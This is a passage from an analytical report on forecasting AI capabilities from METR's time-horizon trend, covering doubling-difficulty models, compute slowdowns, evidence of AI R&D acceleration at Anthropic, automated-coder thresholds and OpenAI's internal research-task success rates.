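Here *a*₀ and *h*₀ are the starting heights for the AI and the human, and *a* and *h* are their slopes. As the AI's slope approaches the human's, the horizon goes to infinity. One commenter objected that extra time brings less and less progress and eventually none. Kokotajlo agreed that the straight lines were too simple, but found that curved ones led to the same conclusion.

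*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* uses METR's data to estimate Claude's horizon relative to people. Claude's success rate falls with task length at about the same pace as people's, so the calculated horizon is equivalent to 3.7 million working years. When the two slopes are nearly equal, a tiny error in either changes the result by a huge factor. Ord's *κ* values also still show a clear gap between AI agents and people.

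The same commenter, a physicist, argued that forecasters don't need an infinite horizon to explain superhuman AI. A software engineer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career programming does ten years of it. An AI that reliably completes ten-year tasks therefore exceeds what any one person can do. Kokotajlo replied that an exponential with a lower threshold was a reasonable view, and that forecasters could model it by setting *r* to 1. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes in February 2026. At a constant 4.3 months per doubling, the horizon would reach ten years of working time after 14 doublings, in early 2031.

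Even if the horizon must eventually become infinite, it could grow exponentially until it reaches ten years and superexponentially only after that, which would be too late to affect the forecast. Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged that it was unclear how much the argument implied about the range they were forecasting.

### Shared skills and scarce examples

A second argument for easier doublings does apply to a particular range of task lengths. Managing a month-long project requires planning, dividing the work, noticing when something has gone wrong and changing course. A year-long project requires much the same skills, but going from one-minute to five-minute tasks means learning many unrelated things. Lifland thinks that going from 100-year to 500-year tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one minute to five, and that better planning would help at many points in a long task. *Are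 AI time horizons inherently superexponential?* suggests that an AI able to do weeks of real work might need only slight changes to do years of it, though its author is quite uncertain because AI systems have such different strengths from people.

Hilton doubted that such general skills explain how people manage projects of any length, and thought it unreasonable to put more than about 5% on a superexponential fit to METR's measurements. A member of the forecasting team mostly agreed about the measurements, but the team based its case on the skills argument. The forecaster found it very implausible that doubling a long time horizon would take as much effort as doubling a short one.

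titotal argues that longer tasks could be harder to learn because there are fewer examples of them. An amateur can do a one-week programming job by following tutorials and copying code, but a one-year job calls for someone with years of experience. Language models learn from huge numbers of examples, so the shortage should affect them even more than people. Lifland and Jurkovic had allowed for something similar: each new length might require a lot of training on tasks of that length.

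Each doubling could become harder if models have to practice on longer tasks to learn to do them. Suppose a model needs the same number of practice attempts at every task length, and an attempt at a task twice as long costs twice as much. Each doubling of the time horizon then costs twice as much as the one before. Feedback also gets slower and less informative, since a failure at the end of a year-long project doesn't reveal which of many decisions caused it. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog argued that researchers develop judgment about which experiments are worth running by seeing how earlier ones turned out, so even a very intelligent system will learn slowly where experiments are slow.

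If the skills argument is right, models can avoid most of this cost by practising on shorter tasks. Redwood Research agrees that developers generally can't train models on tasks as large as the ones people will give them, but thinks skills may carry over from smaller tasks fairly easily. It observed agents completing months of easily checked work, but their judgment was poor in many fields, was improving more slowly than their other abilities and didn't carry over well from one field to another. Doublings could therefore get easier in software with good tests but harder in work that depends on judgment.

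### From one week to one year

A 10% reduction per doubling is hard to grasp intuitively, but its effect over several doublings is easier to judge. The table compares going from one hour to one 40-hour week (5.3 doublings) with going from one week to one 2,000-hour year (5.6 doublings).

| Difficulty factor *r* | Second stretch compared with the first | Length of the second stretch if the first takes 20 months |
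|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 times as long | 12 months |
| 0.92 | 0.67 times as long | 13 months |
| 1 | 1.06 times as long | 21 months |
| 1.1 | 1.8 times as long | 36 months |

Lifland and Jurkovic estimated by judgment that the second stretch might be about twice as easy, and titotal wanted a measurement to support this. For the newer model, Lifland wrote down how hard various jumps seemed, without knowing what *r* they implied, and then chose a value that roughly matched them. He also gave some weight to how well the curve fitted past data.

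Both stretches can eventually be timed. The 50% horizon reached 50 minutes in February 2025 and had passed METR's 16-hour limit by May 2026, so the first stretch probably took around a year and a half to two years. Timing the second will require tasks that take people weeks or months, and METR has had to estimate the length of most of its long tasks. But if those estimates were wrong by a factor of two, the second stretch would change by only about one doubling out of 5.6, which is less than the difference between 12 months and 21. The comparison assumes that computing power and research effort keep growing at the same pace. If AI speeds up AI research, the second stretch could be short even with an *r* of 1.

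The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons could provide evidence sooner. Lifland predicts that success curves will flatten as agents get better at long tasks, which would widen the gap, but he told AXRP that this may not be happening yet. Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was about ten times its 80% horizon, twice the usual ratio, but Barry's tests suggest that much of the difference came from how METR fitted the curve.

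Zhao proposes having agents repeatedly attempt versions of the same task at several lengths, and inserting errors to see whether they recover. This would help distinguish changes in the failure rate during a task from differences between tasks. Developers could test the data-scarcity argument by training a model only on tasks of up to a day and measuring how much it improves on tasks that take a week. If it improves about as much on the long tasks as on the short ones, a shortage of long examples matters less than titotal expects.

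## What changes when compute and AI research drive the trend?

A trend in calendar time lasts only as long as the things driving it keep growing at the same rate. Developers' computing power has grown exponentially throughout METR's series, so a chart of horizons against dates can't show how much of the rise came from compute. Doublings could take longer if compute growth slows, or come sooner if AI takes over part of the research, even if each doubling needs the same amount of compute and research as the last. A difficulty factor measured in months therefore combines how much input a doubling needs with how quickly that input arrives.

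### Horizon growth and compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, separate the two with a pair of equations. The first makes the horizon *H* depend on effective compute, which is training compute *C* multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms, *A*:

*H* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

The function *F* can have any smooth shape. Write *g*(*X*) for the growth rate of a quantity *X*, meaning the slope of its natural logarithm over time. The chain rule then gives

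*g*(*H*) = *ε* × [*g*(*C*) + *g*(*A*)]

where *ε* is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.

The second equation describes where better algorithms come from. Developers find them by running experiments, which use an amount of compute *E*:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

Economists use the same equation for the growth of ideas in general. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that algorithms improve at a rate proportional to *E*^*λ*/*A*^*β*. As *A* rises, the same experiments bring smaller percentage gains, because researchers have already found the easier ideas. The rate holds steady only if *E*^*λ* grows as fast as *A*^*β*, which requires

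*g*(*A*) = (*λ*/*β*) × *g*(*E*)

If algorithms improve faster than the steady rate, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the scale of experiments, and progress slows back to that rate. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that half of any gap closes within months while compute keeps growing at its recent pace.

They also assume that training and experiments each take a fixed share of total research compute. Both then grow at its rate, *g*, and

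*g*(*H*) = *ε* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × *g*

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon and research compute each grew at a roughly constant rate, so *ε* must have been constant too. The horizon is then a power law in effective compute. If *ε* stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the horizon's growth rate, so a seven-month doubling time becomes 14 months.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate *ε* at about 0.45 and take *λ*/*β* at OpenAI to be about 0.95. With those values, the horizon doubles 0.89 times for each doubling of research compute. Without algorithmic progress, doubling the horizon would take about 4.6 times as much training compute.

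### How good is the evidence for proportionality?

Two exponential trends over the same six years aren't enough to establish that one causes the other, because staff and spending also grew. Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked for models that used the same algorithms but different amounts of compute, such as the different sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They measured Llama's horizons on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the other horizons from benchmark scores.

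On logarithmic axes, a single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation within each model family and benchmark, over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The points levelled off for the largest models. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the ratio of data to model size varied. Adjusting for this raised the share explained to 95%, but a curve in which *ε* falls as compute rises explained slightly more, at 97%. Whitfill and colleagues consider the results broadly consistent with their theory but not decisive.

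The equations also leave out researchers. Adding OpenAI's human staff, who had been growing 1.6-fold a year, makes little difference, since halving compute growth then slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Adding AI systems that do research could change much more. Because compute is the only input to research in the model, no AI, however capable, can speed up the search for algorithms. The model therefore excludes by assumption a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps accelerating its own improvement without extra compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their forecasts would hold only until such an acceleration began.

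### Delays from a compute slowdown

For future compute, they used OpenAI's projections of its spending to 2030, as *The Information* reported them, and assumed that the computation a dollar buys would keep growing at its past rate. On those figures, compute grows at close to its old pace until about 2028, then more slowly. A one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend predicts. At 80% success, it arrives seven years later than the trend predicts.

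The delay is longer for the 80% horizon than for the 50% horizon because more of the doublings come after the slowdown. Suppose the horizon doubles every seven months for three years, then every 14 months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon is 50 minutes, which is 7.6 doublings short of one month. About five of those doublings come before the slowdown, and the other two and a half take 17 months longer than they would have without it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon is ten minutes, which is ten doublings short of one month. Almost half of those come after the slowdown, so the delay is 34 months.

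If *ε* falls as compute rises, as it does in the slightly better curve, the delays grow because each doubling needs more compute than the last while compute is growing more slowly. The one-week horizon at 50% then arrives seven years late instead of two.

Whitfill and colleagues describe the scenario as mainly illustrative, and newer data cast doubt on its dates. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. If the horizon doubles every 4.3 months from there, it will reach one month by the middle of 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. That would eliminate the projected delay to a one-month horizon, but not the delay to a horizon of several years. The faster pace is also hard to reconcile with the model, in which horizon growth can speed up for long only if compute growth speeds up first.

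### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model of December 2025 also counts in effective compute, but it allows each doubling to become easier and AI to speed up the research. It still begins with METR's chart. A forecaster extends the trend, judges what horizon an automated coder would need, and so obtains the effective compute required to build one. (An automated coder is an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff.)

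Let *x* be the growth in the logarithm of effective compute since the start of the forecast, and let *x*₁ be the growth required for the horizon's first doubling. The calendar-time formula for the horizon still applies, with *x* in place of *t* and *x*₁ in place of *T*₀.

The project calls *r* the "doubling difficulty growth factor". At the default of 0.92, each doubling needs 8% less growth in effective compute than the one before, and the horizon becomes infinite when *x* reaches 12.5 times *x*₁. This point is an amount of effective compute, so its date depends on how fast developers get there, whereas in *AI 2027*'s method the date followed directly from the first doubling time.

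That pace depends on how quickly developers add computing power and improve their software. Growth in computing power may slow as developers reach limits on chips, investment, energy and hiring. AI can speed up software progress by automating coding, which lets a company run experiments faster, and by improving "research taste", which means choosing more promising directions and learning more from each experiment. Extra coding help has diminishing returns, because a company with plenty of code still has to wait for its experiments to run. In most of the project's simulations, software accounts for more than half of the progress towards artificial general intelligence.

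The equation for ideas shows when this feedback can sustain itself. Add research labour, *L*, as Whitfill and colleagues do in an appendix:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × (*E*^(1−*α*) × *L*^*α*)^*λ*

If experimental compute stays fixed and AI does the research, with its effective labour growing as *A*^*m*, the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(*αλm* − *β*). If the exponent is positive, each improvement in software makes the next arrive sooner. If it is negative, progress slows until someone adds compute. Whitfill and colleagues put *α* at about 0.67 for OpenAI, so the exponent is positive when *m* is above about 1.6, meaning that a 1% improvement in software would have to raise the effective research workforce by more than about 1.6%.

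The outcome in the AI Futures Model also depends on two competing rates: how fast AI's research taste improves and how fast new ideas become harder to find. Its simulations range from superintelligence within months of fully automated research, if taste improves fast enough, to an acceleration that fades and has to wait for more compute.

The difficulty factor strongly affects when the feedback starts. When a commenter on the project's blog set it to 1, the predicted arrival of the automated coder moved to 2042, about a decade later than in the project's own forecasts. With constant difficulty, more effective compute must accumulate before coding is automated, and AI's help in accumulating it also comes later. If compute growth slows in the meantime, the extra doublings happen during the slower years.

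Assumptions about feedback matter as much. With its new model, the project forecast full coding automation three to five years later than with its previous one. It attributes most of the change to expecting smaller research speedups before full automation, and less to new evidence about AI. With Eli Lifland's parameters, the model gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder. He moved his own forecast to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and for shortages of training data, which the model doesn't represent separately.

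In February 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa published a simpler version of the AI Futures Model with only eight parameters. According to METR's *Notes*, the page that lists its informal research, Kwa's model predicts that AI will automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032, which is a broader milestone than automating coding. Both models give dates in the early 2030s, but this is weak confirmation of either because Kwa's model was built from the other. Kwa's result does suggest that a date in that range doesn't depend on all the detail of the larger model.

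### Easier doublings and faster research

An *r* below 1 and faster research both bend METR's line upwards. The table shows their combined effect on the number of months until the 80% horizon reaches ten years of work. It starts from Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 70 minutes, about 14 doublings below that, and the first doubling takes 4.3 months.

| Growth rate of log effective compute | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.92 |
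|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 60 months | 37 months |
| Halves after two years | 97 months | 50 months |
| Doubles after two years | 42 months | 31 months |

The doublings take 37 months in total if each is easier than the last and research moves at a steady pace. If their difficulty stays constant but research doubles in speed after two years, they take 42 months. The measured horizons are so noisy that these two cases would be hard to tell apart on METR's chart, but a shortage of compute would affect them very differently.

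In principle, a forecaster could distinguish easier doublings from faster research by plotting the horizon against effective compute instead of the date. The line would still bend upwards if doublings are getting easier, but would be straight, with models spaced further apart along it, if research has only sped up. But effective compute includes algorithmic progress, which forecasters often infer from capability. Whitfill and colleagues, for example, estimated that algorithms became 3.5 times as efficient each year (95% interval about twofold to 37-fold) by calculating the efficiency growth needed to explain METR's trend. Using such an estimate to test the shape of the trend would be circular, so the test needs a separate measure of efficiency, such as the compute required to reach a fixed training loss.

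Comparing developers can also help explain faster doublings. If long tasks require mostly the same skills, doublings should become easier for any company whose models reach a given horizon. If AI is speeding up research, the company with the best internal models should pull ahead on many kinds of test.

Forecasters can count the same acceleration twice if they don't separate superexponential growth in the horizon from the effect of research automation. Suppose AI assistance caused a recent speedup, and a forecaster takes the speedup as evidence for a low *r*. If the forecaster also adds AI assistance to the model, the forecast will be too early. The AI Futures Project avoids this in its definitions by treating superexponential growth as independent of research automation, but the data used to choose *r* may still reflect both.

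In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd listed easier agentic tasks and more productive researchers as separate explanations for Anthropic's rapid progress in 2026. Todd thought both were less likely than simpler causes, such as Claude Mythos Preview being a much larger model. Its price suggested it was perhaps five times the size of its predecessor, and a jump that large would have brought forward gains that Anthropic couldn't keep repeating.

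### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR staff then worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to look for research feedback. They had access to training data, compute records and scores for unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

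The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). If the rule of thumb that five index points equal one doubling of the 80% horizon also holds for Anthropic's index, this would cut the doubling time from about four months to about two.

The interval doesn't account for every choice METR could have made in its analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that this last estimate may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the speedup, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors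 do.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but stressed that this share was uncertain. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's contribution. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution had grown since.

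Staff members' own estimates were far higher. The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. People answered quickly, and individual productivity is not a measure of how fast a whole company works.

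Kwa (2026) had used a less subjective measure in July, the amount of code merged at Anthropic. The company reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Code is only part of research, but Kwa found that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone should have more than doubled a researcher's output. For example, if output rises with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times the code doubles it. The calculation assumes that each line is as useful and as concise as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with the conclusion.

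Even if every researcher's output truly doubled, capabilities wouldn't keep improving twice as fast. Doubling productivity once eventually adds only 0.3 of a doubling to the horizon, according to the labour equation with Whitfill and colleagues' estimates for OpenAI. Progress speeds up, then slows again as ideas get harder to find. If compute kept growing fourfold a year, the effective research workforce would have to grow about 45-fold every year to keep the horizon growing at twice the old rate.

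METR, too, thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, given diminishing returns and the importance of compute. If its estimate is right, part of the speedup may be temporary, or research labour may matter more than it does in the equation. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in this, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

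METR also lists ways it could be wrong about the size of the acceleration. The speedup could be smaller than it looks, because the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It could also be larger, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the index has at times understated growth in what models can do in practice.

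Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including details relevant to the causes of the speedup. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the material was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgment more than they should for a question this important.

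In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from those models were low.

### From a step to a change of slope

Before the investigation, Anthropic's public models seemed to show that a larger and more expensive model had raised capability once without changing the slope of the trend. Claude Mythos Preview scored well above the trend in the spring of 2026, but Claude Opus 4.7 then fell back on the old line, according to a discussion of *Over eight months of progress in two*.

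A one-time step can easily look like a faster trend. Suppose an index rises 15 points a year, and halfway through one year a new family of models adds 10 points at once. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced models from that year has a slope of about 30 points a year, double the true rate. Only later models can show whether the trend has changed, because their scores will keep rising at 15 points a year from the higher level if it was a step, and faster if the slope really increased.

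Some of those later points are scores that Anthropic gave METR for three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR got 1.9 times by adding newer models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that the unreleased models rule out a step at Mythos with no other change, which was a defensible reading of the public models.

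They don't rule out a jump combined with a smaller change of slope. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had Claude redraw METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fitted quite well. The unreleased models also add less information than you would expect from their number. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models and differ from them by less than two points, about three weeks of progress, so dprkay took them to be versions of the same systems. The evidence from the unreleased models therefore depends heavily on Model 4, which dprkay guessed belongs to the larger Mythos line. If it does, comparing it with smaller Opus models would make the trend look too steep.

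The choice between 1.63 and 1.9 affects the forecast. If part of the rise was a one-time step, extending the steeper line wrongly repeats that gain every year. With an earlier rate of 15 points a year, the two slopes differ by four points a year, which is close to one doubling of the horizon under the five-point rule.

A trend's slope can also change without AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that models trained to reason step by step brought a one-time jump in capability and improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves also fitted its measures well, so the precise rate is uncertain. Developers had adopted the new training methods well before coding agents could do much of the developers' work.

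nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests that the same thing happened to Anthropic a year late. The industry's scores on the Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, but OpenAI's models produced that change and Anthropic's showed no sign of it. Anthropic's own slope then roughly doubled in late 2025. If AI research assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the one from reasoning, the frontier should now be moving about four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company appears to have sped up once, by a similar factor.

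This explanation fits the timing of the break and is compatible with METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025. It also fits the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers combined. METR attributes most of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI partly on evidence that nostalgebraist couldn't see. The two accounts lead to different forecasts. A new training method would leave Anthropic on a steeper but straight line until the method's gains run out, whereas research feedback could make the line steeper with each generation of models. One year of scores, which gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the average speedup, is too little to show whether the slope was still rising within that year.

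## What horizon marks the target, and does it carry over to real work?

A forecaster can get a date from a trend line only after choosing which horizon counts as the event. Forecasters using the same METR chart to predict when programming will be automated have chosen horizons that differ by a factor of 80, or more than six doublings.

### The thresholds forecasters chose

The table lists median thresholds at 80% success. The last column shows how many doublings separate Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of 70 minutes from each threshold, assuming 2,000 working hours per year.

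| Forecaster | Threshold | 80% range | Doublings above 70 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, April 2025 | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years | 14.1 |
| Jurkovic, April 2025 | 1.5 months | 16 hours to 2 years | 7.7 |
| Kokotajlo, until early 2026 | 3 years | – | 12.3 |
| Kokotajlo, from early 2026 | 1 year | – | 10.7 |

Lifland's ten-year figure comes from converting an estimate for real work to METR's scale. Lifland and Jurkovic put the median required horizon on an AI company's real work at six months, if the best engineers set the times and have strong incentives to be quick. On METR's tasks, with METR's way of timing people, the median is ten years, which is 20 times as long, or 4.3 doublings. The conversion also adds uncertainty, widening the 80% range from about nine doublings on real work (one week to 12 years) to almost 14 on METR's scale.

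Jurkovic's threshold of a month and a half is a quarter of even Lifland's figure for real work. So even if Jurkovic made no allowance for the difference between METR's tasks and real work, the two would still disagree by two doublings about the length of project a superhuman coder must be able to handle. Jurkovic's threshold is close to the one-month projects that both forecasters used as a milestone in their second method, which counts the other differences between benchmark and work separately.

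Kokotajlo cut the required horizon from three years to one, a difference of 1.6 doublings. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the cut to how impressive Opus 4.6 was. If a model with a 70-minute horizon is already more useful than expected, a company may be able to do without its programmers at a shorter horizon than expected. But the same update added Opus 4.6 to the trend data and shortened Kokotajlo's doubling time from 5.5 months to four, so one model helped change both the doubling time and the required horizon.

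By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead were unsure which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Their simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2 and the threshold for an automated coder at 20, so uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings. The full model's median threshold is 32, which takes another 0.7 of a doubling.

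This disagreement is much narrower than the one over horizons, but present uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found speedups of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought were too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An Anthropic staff survey found an average of 4. Reaching 20 takes 8.9 doublings from 1.04 and 2.7 from 4, so much of the uncertainty is now about the current uplift rather than the threshold.

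### What METR's tasks leave out

In May 2025, when the best models had horizons of about an hour, *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025) asked why there wasn't more automation. Most emails take less than an hour to write, yet people were still writing them.

METR designs its tasks to be fair to someone who has never seen the project, and advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project would often be faster, so the recorded times probably overstate how long experts take. Real work also draws on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with the code, and it usually involves other people.

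Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes five more differences that Kwa and colleagues listed in the original paper:

- A program can score every task, which leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgments.
- No task requires the AI to coordinate or compete with other agents.
- Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource.
- Very few punish a single mistake.
- The environment usually stays the same unless the AI changes it.

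Lifland and Jurkovic tried to price such differences one by one. Their second method starts from an AI that can do one-month projects with clear instructions, tests and a modest amount of code. It then adds the months of progress, at the 2024 pace, needed to remove each simplification. Professional forecasters from a company called FutureSearch made their own estimates:

| What the AI must also handle | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
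|---|---|---|---|
| Codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| No tests, only a vague description | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| An AI company's own specialised projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Anything the forecasters overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

Lifland's medians add up to about 18 months, close to what 4.3 doublings take at 4.5 months each, so the two methods imply a similar gap. FutureSearch's medians add up to 48 months. All three sets of estimates rest mostly on judgment. The biggest named item in both Lifland's and FutureSearch's lists is working without feedback from tests.

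### Evidence on messier work

Kwa and colleagues tested the effect of these differences within their own suite. They scored every task of a minute or longer on 16 "messiness" factors and compared the messier half with the tidier half. No model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin argues that this should have been METR's headline result because those tasks are the most realistic.

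A raw success rate also depends on task length, so the 30% figure doesn't isolate the effect of messiness. Models improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks, which matters more for a forecast and suggests that messiness lowers the trend line without changing its slope. This evidence is limited, though, because a program could score even the messiest of these tasks.

METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels. For example, horizons for operating a computer by sight are five to seven doublings behind those for software. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, each equal to 3.3 doublings. In another follow-up, METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it graded their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

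The November 2026 update included tasks that depend on judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

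These results show that a gap exists, but a test that every model fails can't measure how fast models are improving. Two years of steady improvement below the pass mark would look the same as no improvement. The gap could plausibly widen, because developers have improved models' coding and maths largely with reinforcement learning, which is hard to use when nobody can quickly check whether an answer is good.

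### Who set the human times?

Witkin's more serious complaint is about the people METR timed. For the tasks lasting from a minute to 30 hours, Kwa and colleagues used 286 successful attempts at 97 tasks, or about three per task. METR recruited most of these people through its employees' professional networks. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, so they earned more in wages the longer they took. Witkin concludes that no one can generalise from such a small, unusual sample to software engineers as a whole.

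The bonuses for success and speed pushed the other way. Even if everyone worked slowly, the slope would be wrong only if people padded long tasks more than short ones, or if the sample changed with task length. But slow work would distort a threshold in years, because "ten years" on METR's scale means ten years for people like METR's contractors. A forecaster who has the best engineers in mind must guess the conversion.

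Of the 35 task families Witkin could identify, 11 had public solutions and another ten had public tasks, so models may have seen them in training. But leaving out the public tasks shortened Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by only 0.7 of a doubling. None of this supports Witkin's view that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark.

### OpenAI's record of its own research

OpenAI has published two reports in 2026 on how well its agents do the tasks its researchers give them. For the September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI classifier reviewed the researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimated how long each task would take a person, and judged whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the latest six months needed at least one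 human intervention.

The November report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), has the same main title but an updated method, and counts only tasks that agents completed without intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those for launching one, and 25% of those for writing code to run models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates for broader categories, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

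OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) points out that the rise therefore doesn't by itself show that capability improved.

### Naam's argument

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these data to argue that benchmark forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do at work. Naam puts the 80% horizon on internal research tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Horizons inferred from capability-index scores are 33 and 41 times as long, a gap of just over five doublings. The forecast in the original *AI 2027* scenario is too high by a factor of more than 100.

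The benchmark side of this comparison looks reasonable. It implies an 80% horizon of about nine hours for the OpenAI comparison. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by *The Information* that in METR's update, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take people about a work week. If that is a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, the usual fivefold ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons gives about eight hours at 80%.

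But METR and OpenAI don't count successes in the same way. METR gives an agent everything it needs at the start. OpenAI's November figures don't count a task as a success if a researcher stepped in, whether because the agent was failing or to add something the original request left out. If half of the successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks still involved help in October, including them would raise the rate from 35% to 70%. If success falls with task length as steeply as METR usually finds, that would make the horizon 5.5 times as long.

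METR and OpenAI may also base their task times on different kinds of workers. METR's times come from people new to the project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long one of OpenAI's own researchers would take, this could explain as much as 3.3 of the five doublings. The gap would still matter, since a company deciding whether to replace its researchers cares about their speed, not a freelancer's. OpenAI's decision to leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes works in the opposite direction, because it probably excluded some of the messiest work.

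### A constant gap or a widening one

Naam's claim about growth matters more for a forecast. Let *G* be the benchmark horizon *H* divided by the horizon on real work, *W*. Then

log₂ *W* = log₂ *H* − log₂ *G*

If *G* stays at 32, the line for real work runs five doublings below the benchmark line and parallel to it. Every forecast date moves back by the time five doublings take, and nothing else changes. If *G* grows, the line for real work is also flatter. With a benchmark doubling time of *D* and a gap that doubles every *D*_G months, the doubling time on real work, *D*_W, follows from

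1/*D*_W = 1/*D* − 1/*D*_G

Naam reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark forecasts predict, which would mean *G* is growing.

The two rows of OpenAI's data allow a rough check. In March, agents succeeded 23% of the time on two-to-four-hour tasks, and in October they succeeded 35% of the time on four-to-eight-hour tasks. The task length at which agents succeed 23% of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months, whatever the shape of the curve relating success rate to task length.

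We can estimate horizons by drawing METR's logistic curve through the two rates for each month, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long (the geometric midpoints of the bands). The last row of the next table uses the same steepness for both months.

| Reading of OpenAI's data | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
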